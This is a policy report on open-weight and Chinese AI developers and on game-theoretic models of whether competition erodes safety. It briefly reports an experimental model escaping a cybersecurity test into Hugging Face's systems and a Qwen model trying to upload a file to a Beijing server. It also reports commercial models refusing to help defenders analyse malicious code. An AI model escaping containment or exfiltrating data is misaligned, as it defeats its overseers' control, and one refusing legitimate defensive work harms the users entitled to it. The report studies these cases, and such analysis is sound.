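# Open-weight and non-US AI developers: does competition from less careful labs undermine safe development?

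## The developers and the worry about them

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, and they do not all take the same care. Some spend months testing a model for dangerous abilities, build protections against misuse, and sometimes hold a model back. Others do less of this, or disclose less of what they do. Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, fear that careless developers make it impractical or pointless for others to be careful. They most often name Mistral, in France, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which let anyone download many of their models.

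Suppose a developer has finished a new model, and its testers find that it can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's computers. The engineers want two more months to build and check protections. A rival is about to release a similarly capable model without any. Waiting would lose the developer two months of sales, and perhaps some customers permanently, but releasing now would mean selling a model that its own staff consider unsafe. Waiting also may not protect the hospital, since an attacker could use the rival's model. People disagree about how often developers face this choice and how companies and governments should respond.

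### Open and closed models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model can do. The largest models have trillions of them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access. These models are called closed because outsiders can use them only through the developer's own service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call these models "open source", but the term is loose because the developers usually don't release the training data and code, as Hall notes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

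"Anyone" is also slightly imprecise. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the most capable open-weight models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, so many users rent them from hosting companies. Some licences permit almost any use, while others set conditions that only restrain people who intend to obey them.

The difference matters because it determines how much control a developer keeps over safeguards against misuse. Developers train some safeguards into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. They add others around the model, such as input and output filters, account monitoring, and bans. The developer of a closed model controls all of these and can tighten them on the day it discovers a problem. Once weights are public, the filters and bans protect only the developer's own service. Anyone running a separate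 copy can leave them out and can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Safeguards can also hinder honest users. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Hall reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The staff then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The episode also complicates any simple ranking of developers by safety, because the model that escaped belonged to a leading closed developer.

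Several leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A developer can follow its framework poorly, or do careful work without one. A careful developer here therefore means one that gives up speed or revenue to test, safeguard or hold back its models, and developers do this to different degrees. How much this care matters depends partly on how close a developer is to the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, because a careless developer far behind it can release little that is not already available.

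### Who the developers are

Six companies come up most often.

- Mistral, in Paris, sells to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. It has kept some models closed, including Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, but released the weights of its current flagship, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026.
- DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, is the most consistently open. It published DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use with almost no conditions, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.
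- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Users downloaded open Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, against 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Those are Hugging Face's counts, as reported by Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. Alibaba now holds back its best model. It launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 with closed weights, Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.
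- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. It typically sells access first and publishes the weights a week or two later.
- Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu, another Beijing company, and makes the GLM models. It releases weights, but wrote its own licence for the latest flagship, GLM-5.3.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, is the least discussed of the six. It announced in August 2026 that it would open a new model, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

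Webster suggests that Chinese startups openly release models that are expensive to build because the attention helps them attract investors and staff. US limits on chip sales also leave these companies with too little computing power to serve many customers while training the next model. Open release eases this shortage because customers who run the weights elsewhere don't need the developer's chips. Neither motive has much to do with safety. The same is true of closing a model to protect revenue, which a company can do whether or not it makes anyone safer.

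### From Mistral 7B to Kimi K3

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023, as a bare download link. The company said in its announcement that the chat version had no moderation mechanism. Anthropic had published its safety framework eight days earlier. Mistral 7B was small and well behind the leading models in capability, and the objections to it were mostly about principle and what later models might do.

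Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that many Chinese developers were then building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. That dependence did not last. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Its ability and low cost startled investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had in US stock market history. R1 also changed the argument about careless rivals. Leading American developers had been able to treat open-weight models as lagging behind and posing little commercial threat, but now executives and officials in Washington had to consider that a Chinese company might match a new kind of model within months and release it for free. Baidu, a Chinese technology company that had kept its models closed, began releasing some of its flagship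 models openly.

The releases came faster in 2026. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April (DeepSeek, 2026). On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and within a day it had passed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China. Moonshot wrote in its launch post, however, that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai launched new flagships in the first half of August. That month, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count that Hall cites.

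Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for encouraging open source in a speech in Shanghai the day after the K3 launch. In the same speech he asked for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster therefore thinks some observers misread the speech as a decision to back open release whatever the risk. On his reading, the Chinese government could stop the releases but has so far judged the risk acceptable, and it has not decided what would change its mind.

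By the autumn, the gap to the frontier looked small on at least some measures. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 55. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, less than two weeks before Alibaba launched its flagship model without releasing the weights.

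### Non-US, open-weight, less careful

Public discussion tends to treat these three properties as one. They overlap, but the exceptions are numerous and some are large.

Some American companies release model weights. Meta released Llama's before Mistral had released anything, Google releases those of its Gemma models, and OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 after delaying them for extra safety tests. Chinese companies keep some models closed, as Alibaba has now done with Qwen4-Max.

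Being based in the United States does not guarantee that a developer is careful, either. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without an accompanying safety report. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, publicly called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Google had drawn similar complaints that spring for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before publishing any safety documentation. Both models were closed, and their developers had ample money for testing.

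Some Chinese open-weight developers have given something up for safety. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to harden the model first. It released the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). This is more durable than adding refusals, because a user who removes the refusals still has a model that lacks some of the skill, although further training might restore it.

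These are the companies' own accounts, and the sacrifices were modest. Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks, compared with two months in the hospital example, and the company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for its predecessor. Still, a developer indifferent to misuse would have had no reason to accept even a two-week delay.

Mistral's case shows that people can disagree about what counts as care. Before releasing the weights of Large 4, the company had security firms and state authorities attack the model for about three weeks. But Mistral also advertises that Large 4 will reproduce a real software vulnerability on request, a task on which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse. Critics can call that a missing safeguard. Mistral answers that defenders have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that its model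 refuses plainly malicious requests. Mistral reports that in its own test, Large 4 refused about 97% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 84% for Google's Gemma 4.

Releasing a model's weights still limits what even a careful developer can achieve, because the developer gives up the safeguards that run around the model. But it does not show that the developer was careless.

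### Three claims inside one worry

The claim that less careful rivals undermine safe development can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The simplest worry is that the rival's own models may harm people directly, either because a criminal uses one or because one misbehaves unprompted. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Such claims have to be judged by testing the rival's models, and they would matter just as much if no careful developer existed.

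The racing argument holds that rivalry leads developers to take less care than each would take alone, so that the developer in the hospital example cuts its two months to two weeks. Checking this requires looking at what careful developers do under pressure. The argument can work whenever a rival's model is good enough to take customers, even if the model isn't dangerous and the rival isn't careless, Chinese or open. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another at the frontier, and it is quite possible that most of the pressure on each comes from the other two.

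Another argument is that restraint is futile because whatever one developer withholds, another will supply. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar argument in Hall's article. He says that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. The strength of this argument depends on how soon a rival releases a comparable model. If the rival's unprotected model comes out ten days into a two-month delay, the delay has kept the ability from attackers for ten days. If the rival is six months behind, the hospital has the full two months to repair its systems.

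The futility argument also does not cover accidents with a developer's own model. It applies to misuse, where an attacker can switch to another model, but if a model might escape its developer's control, holding it back prevents that escape whatever anyone else releases. Every developer can also make the same argument. A company that publishes weights can say that its marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools and models, is small because others already offer something similar. If everyone reasons this way, each release can look harmless while the total danger grows.

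The two claims are also in tension. If restraint is useless against misuse, a careful developer that abandons it under competitive pressure gives up little protection against misuse, which somewhat weakens the racing argument. Anyone who asserts both claims at full strength needs to explain what the lost care would have accomplished.

### What people propose, and what they dispute

People who take the worry seriously have drawn different conclusions from it. One camp wants careful developers, or the United States as a whole, to stay far enough ahead that they can pause for safety work. Its main policy tool is export controls, the US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A second camp defends open-weight competition. It thinks the greater danger is a few companies or one government controlling the technology, and it sees rivals such as Mistral and DeepSeek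 as part of the remedy. A third camp wants the leading developers and countries to slow down together, so that nobody loses by waiting. Its more moderate members talk about pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. The camps disagree about how careful Mistral and the Chinese developers are beyond what they announce at a launch, how many months these developers trail the frontier, and how much of their progress depends on copying from the leaders. It is also unclear whether competition from them has changed what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google does, as opposed to what those companies say when they argue for or against regulation. Any plan to slow down together also needs rules that can bind a company in another country, including one whose weights are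 already on thousands of other people's machines.

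## The racing argument and its mathematics

Nobody can observe the same company both with and without its rivals, so researchers have mostly studied the racing argument with game theory. They specify what competing developers can do and what each outcome is worth to them, then work out what self-interested developers would choose. These models are useful mainly for showing which assumptions the argument needs, some of which look doubtful for AI. They are not evidence about how actual developers such as Anthropic or Moonshot behave.

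### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the usual starting point, a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's safety level then matters. With probability s the winner's AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.

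A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the team minds a rival winning safely. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

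Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all of them choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if the formula exceeds 1.

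When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level depends only on e and its lead over the second-placed team.

The table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 1. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability is just enough to offset the competitive disadvantage of complete safety.

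| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity never makes the race safer under any information condition. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is one of the weak teams that take risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, for instance, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

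Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Such a team must pick one safety level for every situation it might be in, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a specific reason to cut safety. At maximal enmity, full public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge, but at low enmity and low µ it can be, as the first row shows. Developers today are probably nearest to the public condition, since leaderboards and released weights show each of them roughly where the others stand.

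### Two teams and a known lead

The case of two teams with public information is simple enough to work by hand. Let the leader be ahead by D and choose safety s. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety more than D below the leader's, so its chance of ending up with a working AI is at best just under s − D. If it accepts defeat instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that at s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if

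s − D > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e without falling behind, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or above. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the top team.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower would overtake with a level just under 0.4, and the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.4 to about 0.2. The leader cuts its precautions because a higher safety level would tempt the follower to gamble, even though the leader would win at either level if the follower didn't try to overtake.

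### A rival that takes no precautions

The paper assumes that every team weighs disaster in the same way, while the worry about careless labs is about a rival that weighs it differently. The model extends easily to this case, but the extension is this report's, not a result from Armstrong and colleagues.

If the leader and its lead stay the same but the follower's safety is fixed at zero, whatever the leader does, then the follower's score equals its capability. The leader stays in front only if its own safety is no higher than D. If it loses, disaster is certain because the winner has taken no precautions, so losing is worth 0 to the leader. The leader therefore chooses safety D, the highest level that keeps it in front. With D = 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

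The leader now chooses a safety level of 0.2 however much enmity it feels towards its rival. Setting e = 1 in the original formula gives the same result, so one careless rival has the effect of maximal enmity. A careless entrant therefore does the most damage where relations were good. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.2, two ordinary teams would reach complete safety, but if a careless team replaces the follower, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2.

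The leader can increase its safety level one for one with its lead over the careless rival. A leader that is 0.5 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.5 without falling behind, and a leader that is a full point ahead can ignore the rival. This is the simplest mathematical case for a policy of staying ahead.

Now suppose there are three teams: a leader, an ordinary follower with e = 0.5 that is 0.1 behind, and a careless rival that is 0.3 behind. The ordinary follower limits the leader to 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The careless rival would allow 0.3, so removing it from the market would not make the leader any safer. It starts to matter only when it comes within 0.2 of the leader. In this model, a careless developer that trails the frontier adds no pressure if the developers at the frontier are already pressing one another harder.

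The extension is crude. It makes the extreme assumption of zero safety, although Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral have all taken some precautions before releasing weights. The model also counts only disasters caused by whoever finishes first, so it leaves out harm from criminals who misuse an AI system from a developer in third place.

Published models rarely include a careless rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and lists this among its limitations. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is an important exception that models two unequal states, which must decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. But a capable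 laggard in a very hostile race will risk cutting corners on safety to take the lead, and in that case the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

That weakens the claim that a lead makes development safer. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety can only rise as its lead grows. But if the laggard can also cause a disaster by deploying early, widening a small lead may leave the laggard behind but still able to win by taking risks. The claim still seems to hold when the lead is large or when rivals could live with losing, but it is much less secure when the lead is narrow and the rival is determined.

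### What if the winner does not take everything?

Armstrong and colleagues model a race with one finish and one winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, observes that existing models still largely focus on winner-takes-all races. But the AI market of 2026 does not obviously look like one, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell frontier models and customers move between them.

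Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, keeps a prize but allows the effect of a lead on a lab's chance of winning to vary. Each lab divides its computing power among making models more capable, safety research and serving customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize without guaranteeing it, and in the main calibration a year's head start multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by 2.5.

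The question for each lab is whether to accept one more month of delay. Delay gives safety research time to accumulate, which lowers the total hazard. If one rule bound every lab, delay would be worthwhile whenever a month cut the cumulative hazard by more than r, the monthly discount rate. A lab that chooses for itself needs a much larger cut:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The term Nr appears because each lab counts only its own share, 1/N, of the hazard its speed creates. The other term is the prize a lab risks losing to each of its N − 1 rivals. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, 33 times what a common rule would require.

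In this calibration, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. If the contest is half as decisive, the racing labs' risk falls to 49%, and if it is twice as decisive, the risk rises to 81%. So labs can race even without a single certain winner, but the risk depends heavily on how much winning matters.

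The percentages deserve little weight, but the direction of the effects is more reliable. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and set κ to produce that behaviour. With 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points. If full-speed development carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

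Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves the shared frontier for all. Each therefore bears the full hazard it creates and slows to the pace of the common rule. Openness, which people often blame for racing, slows it in this case, but only if every lab publishes everything immediately. As Gan notes, real releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what a lab publishes. Open-weight developers also usually release a finished model without the data and code behind it, and their main competitors release neither.

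Most of this work finds that adding labs increases the risk. In Gan's calibration, two racing labs face a 53% chance of catastrophe, three face 75%, and four or five face 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fixed pool of resources that firms divide between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect to end up worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do this because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they had stayed in the market, so they may as well try to win.

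Gan's main results assume that the industry's total hazard, at a given pace, stays the same however many labs share it. If each new entrant, such as Mistral or Moonshot, instead adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down in response. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, but these numerical results cover only up to five labs and are not a general proof.

### A race without an end

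*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously rather than competing for a prize. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, while firms can advance their capabilities at any speed up to 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

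The outcome depends on how large that risk is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard λ:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable, and two firms that start level at the threshold cannot stay at the safe pace.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

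The factor 1 − g is the speed a firm gives up by keeping to the threshold. Two firms that advance together each gain α − β per unit of capability, while a firm whose rival will race regardless gains the full α from its own advance. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Each firm's best choice depends on what the other will do, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by defecting whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, likewise argues that the comparison fails once each side counts its own chance of doom.

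In this model, the middle range is also where a careless rival causes harm. A firm can pace if its rival will pace too, but its best reply to a rival that always races is to race, up to the higher boundary. In the numerical example, a hazard of 0.9 is high enough for two willing firms to pace, but too low to make pacing the better choice for one firm while the other races. A rival that is merely behind is less of a problem. Risk depends only on the leading firm, so the leader can wait at the threshold while the follower races to catch up, provided that the follower then slows down.

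The 2013 model's warning about information doesn't carry over to a race without an end, where this model reaches the opposite conclusion. Knowing a rival's position tempts teams to cut corners in a single contest, but in a continuing relationship it also lets each firm see whether the other is keeping to the safe pace. If firms can develop models internally for some time before rivals notice, cheating on that pace becomes more attractive, and in the middle range pacing may fail once the delay is long enough.

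*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI may be a race with no finish, in which companies try to stay ahead. It argues that the pressure remains as long as the first mover gains at least a moderate advantage, but warns that this advantage may not exist, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The racing argument is weak if the first mover's advantage is small.

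### When safety costs little, or pays for itself

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Real precautions vary more. A test that finds a fault early may save time later, and a developer would run it with or without rivals. Askell and colleagues note that their argument requires only the weaker assumption that safety work adds less to speed than other work would. Rivalry then threatens the precautions that take more time than they save.

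Teams may skip precautions that slow them only slightly if winning matters a great deal. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams that skip precautions work k times as fast but have a setback with probability p. Suppose the final prize is much larger than everything earned on the way. Two safe teams split the prize, while two unsafe teams split it k times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p. When p exceeds 1 − 1/k, both teams do better if both are safe. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3k).

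If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams behave safely without any rules. Below 0.33, they behave unsafely, and rules would leave them worse off because the risk is worth taking. Between the two, they take risks that hurt them all, and regulation helps. If the speed gain is only 10%, the range where regulation helps widens to about 0.09 to 0.70. Even a slight speed advantage is enough to win the whole prize, so reducing the delay from precautions does not by itself remove the problem.

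Han and colleagues find a different danger in long races, where the income from each step outweighs a distant prize. Most teams then behave safely voluntarily, but in the middle range, where teams' own choices leave them worse off together, they are too cautious, and encouraging risk would raise welfare. Welfare here means the developers' average payoff. It excludes harm to outsiders, who would bear most of the harm from an AI model that could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. This omission weakens the recommendation to loosen the rules. With more teams, the middle range grows in both kinds of race, so in the model there are more cases where safety rules help in a short race and more where encouraging risk raises welfare in a long one.

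Better safety technology also helps less than expected, because developers respond to lower risk by taking more of it. Stafford and colleagues find that this response can reduce or even reverse the benefit when competitors aren't yet deploying the riskiest versions of a technology. In Gan's model, racing labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Forcing every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to about 4%.

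### Customers who want safe products

The 2013 model does not include customers. Askell and colleagues explain that companies selling ordinary products have reasons to make them safe even under fierce competition. Buyers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but these pressures have kept medicines to a minimum standard of safety. If AI companies faced similar pressures, competition could reward them for being careful.

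Askell and colleagues doubt that the pressures on companies to make AI safe are strong enough. A buyer can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and even its developer may not know. Much of the possible harm would also fall on people who never bought the product. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care how far the harm from a disaster exceeds that amount.

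*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a market in which one developer supplies a language model and several firms compete to sell products built on it. Competition among the product firms generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may invest too little, because it doesn't receive all the value that its safety work creates. The racing argument is about developers, so Tsoy's result does little to weaken it, but the result does show that competition among product firms can increase investment in safety.

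Customers also have to keep paying attention. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users who fully trust an AI system stop monitoring it, and its creators can then shift growing risks onto them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which also models regulators, concludes that regulation needs discerning users to work. Neither safeguard does much to protect people outside the transaction.

Relaxing the assumption therefore weakens the racing argument for faults that customers notice and mind, such as unreliable answers or leaked data. The argument stays about as strong for misuse against third parties, where customer demand can even add to the pressure. When safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, as they did for Hugging Face's staff, customers may go elsewhere, which gives the developer a motive to loosen its refusals.

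### Do racers have fixed preferences?

Enmity is fixed in the 2013 model, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between two countries and lets a similar quantity, the size of the winner's advantage, vary. If the race ends safely, the loser misses out only on that advantage. A smaller advantage therefore gives each country less reason to accept extra danger, and self-interest alone may then favour a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

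Preferences may also shift during the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff. It also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

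The experimenters had expected fewer unsafe choices at a limit of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict behaviour either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first move (p = 0.048 with it, p = 0.113 without). Both findings come from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and individuals playing a short game are a weak guide to companies with boards and lawyers. Still, the response to an opponent's last move fits the racing argument fairly well. If developers respond the same way, one careless rival could make others careless even when the actual danger and the prize stay the same.

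Companies may also want things other than profit. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit so that they can study a bad case. They say this isn't realistic, since employees and investors often care what a product does to people, and add that assuming pure self-interest can be self-fulfilling. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms fear disaster only because it would end their profits, and the two researchers note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses. Concern for others therefore weakens the incentive to race. It doesn't remove the problem of the careless rival, because in the extended 2013 model even a leader with no enmity cuts its safety to D.

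### When rivals can cooperate

Askell and colleagues ask what would make it rational for a company to be careful in the hope that others will be too. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival being careful. Call its payoff a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. Care is the better choice when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Five conditions follow, one for each quantity. Cooperation is more likely when:

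- companies trust each other (high p);
- they gain a lot from mutual care (high a);
- they lose little if the other side cheats (high b);
- they gain little by cheating (low c);
- they suffer badly if everyone is careless (low d).

For illustration, suppose a = 10, b = 2, c = 8 and d = 5. A company should then be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to be careful too. If a liability law cut the reward for cheating, c, from 8 to 6, the required trust would fall to about 43%. If c stayed at 8 and customers rewarded the careful company enough to raise b from 2 to 4, it would fall to about 33%. But if the reward for cheating were 12, more than the reward for mutual care, no amount of trust would be enough to justify being careful.

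If a company already knows that its rival is careless, p is zero and the formula reduces to b > d. Care is then worthwhile only if being careful alone is better than joining in the carelessness. Promises and trust-building can't help in that case. Anything that reduces what the company loses by being careful alone can help, such as loyal customers or a comfortable lead, and so can anything that makes shared carelessness more frightening.

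The models differ on whether one company's restraint would lead others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer path, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, near the starting point and with three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep anyway, and they speed up if it is worth less. When one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. On these figures, restraint by one company lowers the risk, which counts against the claim that it is futile, but most of the benefit depends on the others.

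*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that might get an unwilling rival to cooperate without an outside enforcer. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the deal because it would lose more by breaking it. When the rewards of supremacy are high, however, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

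## The case for staying ahead

In the 2013 model, a leader can take more care the further behind its rivals are. Anthropic has built a political programme on a similar idea, arguing that the United States and its allies should hold a large lead over China in AI, partly to leave time for safety work and partly because it fears what an authoritarian government would do with the technology. The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has made versions of the case since January 2025.

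Arguments for staying ahead usually concern a country's lead. A careful company may also want a lead over its competitors. Most of Anthropic's competitors are American, so policies that hold back China do not put it ahead of OpenAI or Google.

### Why it matters who leads

The argument starts from the premise that someone will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that if careful developers stay out, people lose the benefits of the technology or authoritarian powers get it instead. On this premise, a careful developer can still influence who builds powerful AI and how.

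Anthropic then claims that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules and norms for its use. The company mainly fears repression. Authoritarian governments have needed many people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, which has limited their reach. AI could do much of that work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring.

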